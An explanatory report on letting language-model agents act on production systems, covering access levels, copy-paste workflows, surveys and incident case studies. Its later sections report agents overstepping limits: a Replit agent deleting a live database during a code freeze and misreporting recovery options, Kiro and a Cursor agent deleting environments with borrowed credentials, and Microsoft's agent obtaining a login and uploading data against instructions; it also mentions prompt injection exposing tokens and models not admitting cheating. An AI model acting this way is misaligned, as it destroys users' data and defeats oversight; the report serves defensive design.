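# Giving language-model agents access to production systems: the security problems, the copy-paste workaround and the controls needed

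## What does it mean to give an AI agent access to production?

Software engineers use "production" to mean the live systems and data that an organisation's customers depend on, such as the web servers behind an online shop and the database that holds its orders. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until a task is done. Giving an agent access to production means letting it read from those live systems or change them. Language models can now diagnose and repair many production faults, but many organisations will not let a model log in, so their engineers copy commands and output between the model and the live system by hand.

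### The vocabulary of access

Most software teams keep at least one copy of their systems separate from production. Staging is a copy that imitates the live system, so engineers can test a change without customers noticing a failure. If a change breaks the checkout page in staging, the team loses no orders, whereas the same mistake in production stops sales.

People and programs reach a system in two main ways. Shell access gives them a command line on the machine itself, where they can run almost any command, from listing a folder to deleting it. An API (application programming interface) accepts a fixed set of requests, such as "list today's orders" or "add one server". The shell is more useful in an emergency because nobody has to foresee which commands will be needed, but it is much harder to limit for the same reason.

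Both ways usually require a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and allows whatever that identity is permitted to do. For example, any program that can read a configuration file can use a database password stored in it. Administrators usually group permissions into a role, a named set that a person or program can hold, such as an "order reader" role that allows viewing orders but not editing them.

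Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, so a program that compiles the nightly sales report gets only the order-reader role. The rule is meant to shrink the blast radius, the most damage that an identity's worst possible mistake could cause. If the reporting program goes wrong, it may leak customers' orders when it has the order-reader role, but could erase them if it has an administrator's password. Blast radius depends only on permissions, so a more skilful agent with the same password has the same blast radius.

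### The loop, and where the credential enters it

In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company that develops the Claude models defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools "rather than following a fixed script". The model itself only produces text. The acting falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, supplies its context and applies rules. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

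1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out. In Bolin's example the tool call names the shell tool, the command `cat README.md` (print the contents of that file) and the folder to run it in.
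3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls in this way.

The model does not touch any computer system in step 2. The credential comes in at step 3, because the command runs under some identity, and the live system checks that identity, not the model. If the harness runs on the laptop of an engineer who has already logged in to the company's cloud account, a command from the model has all the engineer's permissions there, even though the model never received a password. Tools can also bring their own credentials. An MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, may hold the login to a database. Codex runs its own shell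 tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes the code inside it can reach. But Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits, so the database tool may be unrestricted even when an engineer has confined the shell.

A credential can also enter the prompt at step 4 if a command prints a file containing a key. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a version of this problem in the company's hosted agent service. The first design ran the code Claude wrote in the same sandbox that held the access tokens. An attacker who could plant instructions in text Claude would read (prompt injection) only had to get Claude to inspect its own environment to expose the tokens. Anthropic then moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

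### Five levels of access

Access to production is a matter of degree, which depends mostly on who or what carries out step 3. The table shows how one incident, a shop's checkout starting to fail after a new release, is handled at five levels of access. A deployment pipeline (level 4) is software that runs automatic tests on a code change and then releases it to the live systems. A playbook is a fixed, reviewed and tested sequence of operations that an agent can trigger but cannot alter.

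| Level | What reaches production | The failing checkout |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pasted text only | Nothing from the model | An engineer pastes in the error messages; the model suggests that the release is to blame |
| 2. Commands a person runs | Commands that the model drafts and a person chooses to run | The model writes a command to restore the old version; the engineer runs it and pastes back the output |
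| 3. Read-only tools | The agent's own queries, under a credential that cannot change anything | The agent searches the logs, compares error rates before and after the release, and reports |
| 4. Changes through a reviewed route | Changes that pass through a pipeline or a playbook | The agent submits a code fix to the pipeline, or triggers the standard rollback playbook |
| 5. Direct changes | Any command that the agent's role permits | The agent restores the old version itself, by whatever commands it chooses |

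Levels 1 and 2 are copy-paste mediation, in which the model interacts with the system only through a person. Level 3 is the first level at which an agent can use a credential.

Working examples exist at most of these levels. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. On one team, an operations agent made recommendations and engineers carried them out, which is level 2. Another team kept its agent at level 3, where it wrote bug reports for engineers and modified nothing. Microsoft uses level 4 in its cloud network. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20 agents there that may query network devices but may not write to them. When an agent identifies a repair, it passes the job to one of about 60 playbooks.

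*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, uses a different scale, from L0 to L4, based on which parts of an incident people still handle: watching for trouble, investigating, approving a fix, carrying it out, and steering a repair that takes several steps. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running.) That scale measures human involvement, while the table measures how directly the model's output reaches the live system, so a system can rank high on one and lower on the other. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, already fixes minor incidents without human approval. Critical operations have an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. Even for minor incidents, AI Operator cannot run commands it writes itself. It must send requests to a separate control system, which offers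 a limited set of tools and checks each request before acting on it. On the table's scale, AI Operator falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5.

### Why scripts were there first

Programs were changing live systems without a person typing the commands long before language models could write them. In the automation chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, Google argues that automation brings consistency, speed and reliability to very large services, which have too many machines for people to manage by hand. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends automating every change in *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* (2022), because this removes the opportunity for human error and lets a pipeline test the change before it reaches customers. The pipeline can also stop a change partway or reverse it. AWS's companion guidance, *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*,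 covers staged releases, in which a new version goes first to one machine or a small share of traffic so that a defect affects few people.

Malik and colleagues say that automation earned this trust by being deterministic, reviewable and bounded. For example, if a script deletes log files more than 30 days old, another engineer can read the code and see which folder it affects. The team can run it in staging first and expect it to do the same thing every night. Malik and colleagues also say that engineers can exhaustively test the execution paths of such programs. That overstates how testable most real scripts are, but the contrast with agents doesn't depend on it.

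An agent told to "free up some disk space" has no line of code that states what it will do. It might compress old logs on Monday and delete a folder that looks unused on Tuesday. Its choices can differ even when the instruction is the same, partly because models pick their words with some randomness and partly because the surrounding text or the model version may have changed. Testing therefore helps less than it does with a script. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that people build agents so that they need no step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, too much for most organisations to do it reliably. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported an August 2026 reader survey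 by the trade publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or model feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed within the previous year.

Some of what is lost can be restored, though not all of it by the same means. Bounds on an agent's actions are the easiest to restore, because permissions are enforced outside the model and hold whatever the model produces. At Microsoft, Malik and colleagues found that agents often hallucinate a capability and try to call tools they have no permission to use. The system refuses anything that a policy does not expressly allow. On 1 December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that goes further. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to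 prove that the agents cannot break them. The proof does not show that the rules are adequate, so an agent allowed to restart any server could still restart the wrong one.

Engineers can't predict everything an agent will do by reading its code, but they can review a specific change before it goes live. A pipeline can also test that change in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Google requires every tool that agents use to support a dry run, which predicts an action's effect without performing it.

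Agents have to be tested statistically. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A fix counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right answer, including the program and version to restore, so a vague suggestion to roll back doesn't count. The resulting success rate gives operators less certainty about what an agent will do tonight than they have about the log-deleting script.

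Repeatability is the hardest property to restore, and an agent probably can't be repeatable while it is free to choose its own steps. A playbook restores repeatability for the part that touches the live system. The rollback follows the same steps every time, even though the agent may decide to roll back on one run and not on another.

### How many agents had live access by late 2026

Nobody has a full count of the agents with access to production systems, partly because "agents in production" usually means agents that serve real users, which need not have any power over the underlying servers. Pan and colleagues used the phrase in that sense. They gathered data between April and November 2025, and their survey covered 86 systems in live or pilot use. In 68% of the systems for which they had an answer, the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran fewer than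 five. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these figures are better evidence of how cautiously teams began than of how cautious they are now.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what people are willing to let agents do. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, 56.1% would never grant root or sudo (administrator access), and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Some interviewees ruled out production access altogether. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media. Stated intentions also tend to be stricter than habits, and a third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful about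 permission requests over time.

The best figures on agents' behaviour come from Anthropic's own records. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. The calls included deploying fixes to live web applications, which ranked among the riskier kinds of action. However, Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones.

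Vendors and the trade press have asked about live access more directly, and their surveys show higher numbers than the academic work might suggest, though the vendors have an interest in the answers. LocalStack, whose product lets developers and agents work on an imitation of the cloud, commissioned a survey of 309 developers and managers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to Campus Technology's *Enterprises Are Giving AI Agents Cloud Access Despite Near-Universal Concerns, Survey Finds* (2026), 79% gave agents cloud access for development, testing or staging, and 26% of those said that agents could also reach production. That is about a fifth of all respondents, and "reach" may mean only read access.

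In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Illumio, roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). In VentureBeat's August survey of 140 respondents, 27% already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Among respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Plumb cautions that the two months drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers, so the change may reveal little about companies in general. Earlier in the year, Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, surveyed 1,100 developers and technologists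 and found far more agents in use than a year before, though most organisations still limited what agents could do alone (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

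## How do engineers work with a model that cannot touch the system, and what does it cost?

In copy-paste mediation, an engineer does by hand what the harness does for an agent, running each command and passing the output back to the model. This is slow because every check of the system takes the engineer's time. The model can also reach wrong conclusions because it has only what the engineer pastes.

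### A stuck payment queue

Suppose an online shop puts each new payment in a queue. A program called a worker takes the payments one at a time, charges the customer's card through an outside payment provider, and marks the order as paid in the shop's database. The worker runs in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines) starts and stops software. At 14:24 an alert fires because 310 payments are waiting and the queue is growing. The on-call engineer pastes the alert into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The shop and all its numbers, including the minutes in the table, are invented for illustration.

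| Round trip | The model asks for | The engineer | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker's recent log | Runs `kubectl logs deploy/payment-worker --tail=200` and pastes the last 20 lines | The same line every five seconds: "waiting for provider, order 48213" | 3 |
| 2 | The database row for that order | Opens a database client, queries the order's status and time of last change, and pastes both | "Processing" since 14:02 | 3 |
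| 3 | The pod's status | Runs `kubectl get pods` and pastes the line for the worker | Running, no restarts | 2 |
| 4 | A restart of the worker | Reads the command, runs `kubectl rollout restart deploy/payment-worker` and pastes the new queue length | Still stuck | 4 |

After round trip 3, the model concludes that the worker has hung while waiting for a reply and proposes the restart. The engineer sees nothing wrong with the command and runs it. The new worker starts, takes the first payment in the queue and stops, with the same line in its log.

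The four round trips have taken 12 minutes. In each one, the engineer copied a command from the chat, pasted it into another window, copied the output and pasted it back, for a total of 16 copy and paste steps. The model's replies took perhaps one of the 12 minutes. An agent with read-only tools could have made the three lookups in less than a minute.

An engineer who has to copy text into a chat also can't get the model started until they reach a keyboard. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about on-call work at Anthropic, Palcuie advises engineers to give an agent the query behind an alert instead of copying text into a blank chat. If the agent starts when the alert fires, its first findings are ready when the engineer sits down five or ten minutes later.

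The closest field evidence on how long copying takes comes from security analysts, not on-call engineers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, the team that checks alerts for signs of an attack. The researchers, two of whom worked there as analysts, found that analysts spent much of a shift moving values by hand between browser tabs and waiting for results, and little of it deciding whether an attack was real. One analyst estimated that closing a ticket by hand took 10 to 20 minutes. Another estimated about 15 minutes, or up to an hour for something new, and a third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The analysts gave these figures from memory, and they were copying between their own tools, with no chat model involved. A person who relays text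 to a model does the same copying and also has to read the model's replies.

Giving a model the text does not necessarily make the work easier. *From Logs to Lessons* (Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which eight test engineers at Volvo Cars looked for the causes of real failures in logs that can run to several gigabytes. In half the sessions, the engineers could upload the log to a web tool, which returned a summary written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The engineers with summaries were less frustrated, but they reported more mental effort and time pressure, and their overall cognitive load did not fall. Ten sessions are too few to settle the matter, and a current model would probably write better summaries. The engineers also wanted to refine the summaries as they understood more, which a single upload did not allow.

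### Tools that shorten the loop

Several tools remove part of the copying and still leave a person in control. *llm cmd undo last git commit* (Willison, 2024) introduced an early one. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the tool places a command at the terminal prompt, where the user can edit it, press Enter to run it or cancel. The user no longer has to copy the command from a chat into the terminal, but the output does not go back to the model. When one suggested command failed on some folders in Willison's demonstration, Willison typed a reworded request to get another. Retyping requests like this would be a nuisance in the payment example, where each request depends on the last result.

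The programming assistant Aider has a copy-paste mode for developers who can use a model only through its website. Aider's *Copy/paste with web chat* lists four steps: copy the code out of Aider, paste it into the chat, copy the reply, and paste the reply into Aider. The mode automates the first and last steps by putting the updated code on the clipboard whenever the developer adds a file and detecting when the developer copies a reply. The developer does the two steps in the chat window by hand because most web chat services prohibit automating them. Aider changes code files on the developer's own machine, so this mode would help with fixing the worker's code but not with finding out why the queue had stopped.

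Most of the work in an investigation is copying output to the model, and a shared terminal pane removes the need for it. Swift, a developer who keeps tests, servers and agents in separate panes of one terminal window, had been copying error messages and logs between them by hand. Swift's *Stop Using Your Clipboard to Share Context* describes a plugin that lets an agent read only the panes a person has approved. The person can see which panes the agent can read and withdraw approval at any time. With such a plugin, the engineer in the payment example could have run the log command in an approved pane without pasting anything. Swift does not present the plugin as a security boundary, since an agent with its own unrestricted shell could probably read the other panes anyway.

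A team can also do the copying once, in advance. With boringSQL's tool dryrun, one person with production access exports a description of the database to a file of 200 to 500 kilobytes. Agents then work from the file and need no connection or password. The file describes the tables, columns and indexes and includes statistics on the columns' contents, so an agent can judge, for example, whether a change would lock a large table. The file could also contain some customers' email addresses, because the statistics include each column's most common values and a histogram, which PostgreSQL (the database the tool is for) builds from real entries. boringSQL nevertheless describes the contents as structural metadata, not row data. The file also goes out of date. One exported the night before would help an agent write a good query about order 48213 but could not show that the order was stuck.

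Google has moved further from the clipboard. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe command-line tools there that let engineers work with production systems in ordinary language.

### Why engineers work this way

Some organisations forbid giving a model direct access to their systems. In the Hacker News thread *Would you trust an AI coworker with shell access to your infrastructure?*, one commenter, replying to doctornemesis, wrote that most legal departments would refuse to allow it, as would any compliance officer who heard an honest explanation. The commenter had worked only for companies with highly sensitive data, so the comment reflects the stricter end of the industry.

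Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from security operations centres in 17 organisations. One security chief described a policy that limits what staff may enter into a language model. Such a policy restricts pasting as much as direct access, because the model's provider receives the data either way. Another security chief said employees forwarded company data to their private email to put it into ChatGPT. Copying and pasting by hand keeps credentials away from the model but does little to keep data away from it, and can push that data into channels the company doesn't control. Almost all the practitioners thought that running models on the organisation's own machines would largely solve the leakage problem.

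Many engineers copy text only because nobody has connected the model to the system. Kostyukov (2026), in *Why the agent needs access to the environment*, collected public complaints about this. In June 2026, a user complained on the code-hosting site GitHub that a popular editor's extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could not read output already in the terminal. In December 2025, another user described asking Claude to add logging statements, running the program, pasting the output back, and later asking Claude to remove the statements. A third complaint, from May 2025, was that the agent in GitHub's Copilot could not see the output of its own commands and kept running new ones. Kostyukov is a product manager at Explyt, which sells a coding agent with direct access, and acknowledges not having measured how common the problem is.

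All three users wanted the agent to read more than it could, so their complaints are evidence of unfinished software, not of security policy. Counting them as policy would greatly exaggerate how often companies forbid access. The interviews by Thurner and colleagues fit this reading. Practitioners described the difficulty of connecting a model to many incompatible security products only when they discussed built-in tools, not when they discussed typing into a general chatbot, where pasting lets a person skip the integration work.

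Distrust of the model is a separate reason for copying text by hand, though it is a stronger reason for checking the model's conclusions. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), practitioners wanted AI to analyse monitoring data and draft repairs, but they wanted an explanation and a chance to approve before it changed production. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults from logs. Engineers at first hesitated to act on its summaries during outages, but became willing once each report listed the figures behind it, which they could check in the database themselves. For example, one server address appeared in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests.

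Banstola and colleagues saw the same change when they gave analysts an agent that could query the security tools but not alter anything. The analysts would not rely on its written results, even correct ones, and one repeated every lookup by hand. They used the agent on three tickets in four weeks. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each source page, and the analysts used it on 105 tickets in the next nine weeks. Other things changed in that period, so the screenshots may not account for the whole rise. Still, the analysts got over much of their distrust while the agent kept its access, because they could now see where each result came from.

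Engineers also copy and paste partly out of habit, which predates chat models. *StepFly* (2025) describes how Microsoft engineers following troubleshooting guides copy a query template into a data explorer, fill in details from the incident report and run it. A chat window is easily added to that routine as one more place to paste. Even people with better tools fall back on manual work. During one incident, Palcuie was reading through production logs by hand, without quite knowing why, although the team can point Claude directly at them. A colleague two or three months into the job asked Claude Code and found the failing line of code first.

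Some uses of a model don't need a connection to the system. An analyst who wants to know what an unfamiliar command does, for example, loses little by pasting it into the model. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month record of 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts put to GPT-4. Of these queries, 31% were about understanding or writing commands, and 41% of the conversations were one-off. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that took part in the research, found that only 4% of requests asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

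These motives often coexist in one company. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about obstacles to using agents. The practitioners cited confidentiality, but also the difficulty of giving a model the right context and of qualifying a system whose output varies. A new security rule would remove only the confidentiality obstacle.

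### What the model never sees

The model in the payment example reached the wrong diagnosis. At 14:02 the payment provider rejected order 48213 because its currency field was empty. The worker logged the rejection once, as a warning, and then got stuck waiting for a reply because of a bug. The queue keeps a payment until the worker confirms it, so the restarted worker picked up the same order and got stuck again. The right repair was to set that payment aside and then fix the checkout page that had left the field empty.

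Kostyukov names four points at which information can be lost between a system and a model. The first is the choice of command. The engineer asked for the last 200 lines of the log. At one line every five seconds, that covers less than 17 minutes, so a log fetched at 14:25 began at about 14:08 and missed the warning, which came earlier. The database query also left out useful information. It returned the order's status and time but not its currency, which would have been blank.

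People choose commands to test what they already suspect. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a burst of server errors. Claude traced them to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images, and then to roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same window, most of them still unused. It concluded that the problem was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug with another team.

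Next the person chooses which lines to paste. The engineer pasted the last 20, which were all the same. If the engineer had fetched 300 lines, the warning would have been near the top. Ekström and colleagues found that engineers at Volvo Cars narrowed their logs by experience, intuition and keyword searches. These methods work well for familiar faults, but a search for "timeout" would have missed a warning about currency.

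Software can shorten the text further without warning. *Bug: Agent Cannot Access Terminal Content When Pasted Output Is Large*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes pastes of more than 1,000 lines that reached the model as only a label and a line count. In another thread on the same forum, *Terminal freezes when pasting >1KB text while Claude Code is running*, a reply confirmed a known bug that silently cut text pasted into the terminal at about 1,018 bytes. That is roughly a dozen log lines, so even the engineer's 20 lines might not all have arrived. Kostyukov also quotes a user who tested a tool for shortening command output. The tool hid 314 packages from a list without indicating that anything was missing.

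A model can also lose text it has already been given. When a long conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. A warning about an empty currency field might look irrelevant at first and be gone from the conversation when it matters an hour later. The Volvo Cars tool used summaries from the start. It split a log into chunks, had the model summarise each one separately, and then merged the summaries. If the warning and the long wait fell in different chunks, the model might never have connected them.

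Because copying is slow, both the engineer and the model have a reason to stop investigating early. In the payment example, the database row showed that the trouble began at 14:02, so a careful model would have requested the log from that minute. But that would have taken another three minutes of the engineer's time while payments piled up, and a restart was quick to try.

*Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (2025), by Ehsani and colleagues, examined 433 ChatGPT conversations that developers shared in GitHub issues. According to *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025), missing context was the most common gap in the developers' prompts. In the study, open issues contained 334 prompts with gaps and closed issues contained 107. Hard problems may produce both incomplete prompts and unresolved issues, so the figures don't prove that the gaps kept the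 issues open. The developers were also using older models.

An engineer who pastes a log can also add a sentence of local knowledge that no query would return. Banstola and colleagues' agent was unsure about a series of alerts for software that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed 15 of them as harmless because they knew that students at the university often ran it. A manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft.

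### When an agent can look but doesn't

Direct access would remove the first two losses only if agents used it well, and they don't always. Kostyukov, who has a commercial reason to argue for access, collected several failures. In an April 2026 report, Claude Code wrote 1,700 lines of code for a database after guessing its column names, although it could have logged in to the server to check them. Of its 46 queries, 30 referred to columns that did not exist. In May, another user asked Claude Code whether a database setting was valid for a live application. It said yes without checking, and the application crashed on startup. A Cursor user tried four models with a working connection to a development database, and each one asked the user to run the query. These are individual complaints, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

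Agents that do query a system can still gather too little evidence or misread what they find. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tests how well agents diagnose faults in cloud systems, examines selected investigations in detail. Some agents found the relevant evidence but gave it too little weight. Others confirmed that services could reach one another but did not go on to check the routing or configuration. A query with valid syntax but the wrong conditions could also return misleading evidence. In some cases the agent named the right cause without collecting the evidence for it.

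Palcuie describes a mistake that Claude kept making even with full access to the data. Anthropic's servers store partly processed prompts in a cache. When the cache fails, they have to process those prompts again, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude concluded that traffic had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note about the cache fixed that case, but Palcuie expects Claude to mistake correlation for cause in others.

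An agent with read-only tools could therefore have run the same 200-line command on the payment worker and proposed the same restart. Looking further back would have taken seconds, but something would still have had to prompt the agent to do it. To prevent guessed claims, Kostyukov gives the agent a standing instruction to query a system before stating anything about it and to quote the result. In Kostyukov's own sessions, this removed most of those claims. It would not have caught the payment error, because every claim there rested on a real result and the missing line was six minutes further back.

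## What has gone wrong when agents held live permissions?

An agent that can change a live system can act on a wrong guess before anyone reads it. Three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 are documented publicly in enough detail to reconstruct, and Microsoft has described four smaller failures of its own operations agent. None of the seven involved an attacker. In each case, the agent was doing a legitimate job for people who were entitled to request it.

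### Replit: a code freeze in words only

Replit is an online service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. By the ninth day he had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent in writing: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent deleted the live database anyway. Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had wiped records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It explained that it had "panicked", which does not identify what triggered the deletion.

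The freeze did not change the agent's permissions. SaaStr explained afterwards that Replit apps at the time used the same database for testing and live customers. An agent building an app constantly creates and deletes test data, so it needs write access to the test database, and at Replit that access also covered the live records.

The agent also gave bad advice about recovery. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack quoted Replit documentation that described a rollback covering database changes, so a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

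Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and within three days announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, which lets users discuss changes without the agent making any. Of these changes, the separate database would have stopped this deletion, because it works whether or not the agent obeys instructions.

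### Amazon: the Kiro agent and the misconfigured role

In mid-December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Early in 2026, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and Amazon publicly blamed human error.

Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, according to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off a change, but it had its operator's permissions,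 which a human error had made broader than expected.

Amazon replied that someone had misconfigured a role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual change. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it did not affect computing, storage or databases and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

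These accounts conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Amazon does not deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment, and the press account includes the excessive permissions. Both explanations can be true, because the role made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to carry it out. The main disagreements are about scale. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length. It also said that the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

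Amazon's existing two-person rule failed because it depended on Kiro having narrower permissions than its operator. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which might have stopped the deletion if the review also covers what an agent does with an engineer's role. A separate role for Kiro, without permission to delete environments, would have been more reliable.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a forgotten token

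PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. Railway's API carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production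 database, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. He spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within those three months were still paying for the software but had no accounts in the restored database.

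Accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS lost, probably because the situation changed after Crane's post. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the volume, but it later did. Railway's statement on the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, whether or not customers set up their own. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that by 30 April Crane had also said the data was restored. PocketOS therefore had several days of disruption and emergency work but did not permanently lose three months of bookings.

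Crane and Railway also describe the token differently. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively root, able to do anything. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the widest scope, the whole account, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice of scope obvious.

Restricting where the token worked might not have prevented the deletion. The limits Abdelwahab describes for these tokens are of this kind, and do not separate changing a domain from deleting a volume. A token for managing the live site's domains would have had to work in the live project, which also contained the volume. Limiting the token to domain changes would have protected the database, as would keeping the token out of files the agent could read.

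A delay would have made the deletion harmless. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours so that users could restore them, but volumes deleted through the API were erased immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, reported that the 48-hour delay now applied to the API too.

Crane's post drew attention partly because it included what Crane called the agent's confession. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. It also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, which it quoted. The rule, as quoted, was about git, the tool that stores versions of code, and did not mention databases.

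The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain a disaster can produce a plausible account from the conversation, whatever the real cause was. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models in its experiments whether they had done anything prohibited. The models did not always admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Admissions and denials both need checking against other records. At PocketOS, the request to Railway proves the deletion, but only the agent's words support its claim that it guessed.

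### Four failures of Microsoft's own agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems on Azure, the company's cloud. After running it in production for a year, Microsoft described four failures that led it to redesign the agent's surroundings. These failures caused much less damage than the deletions, but most would have been harder to notice.

During an early test, the agent was preparing a code change when its short-lived GitHub credential expired. The harness was supposed to control which credentials the agent got, but the agent arranged a new login, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the resulting credentials for later use. The researcher approved the request, but the agent should never have been able to make it. Blocking the agent's access to the login process would have prevented this.

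In another failure, an agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it sent the file to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The file was a test image, but a customer's screenshot could have contained names, account numbers or passwords, and the service might have kept a copy. The agent's instructions prohibited the upload, but its network connection allowed it. Blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones would have prevented the upload.

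In a third case, a customer had left a credential in its code repository. The agent found it while investigating a fault, quoted it in its findings, and saved it to its long-term memory with a note never to use it. This put the secret in two more places where nobody would think to look when replacing it. A read-only role would not have helped, because the agent needed to read the repository to do its job. A filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees it might have helped, and Microsoft is testing one internally.

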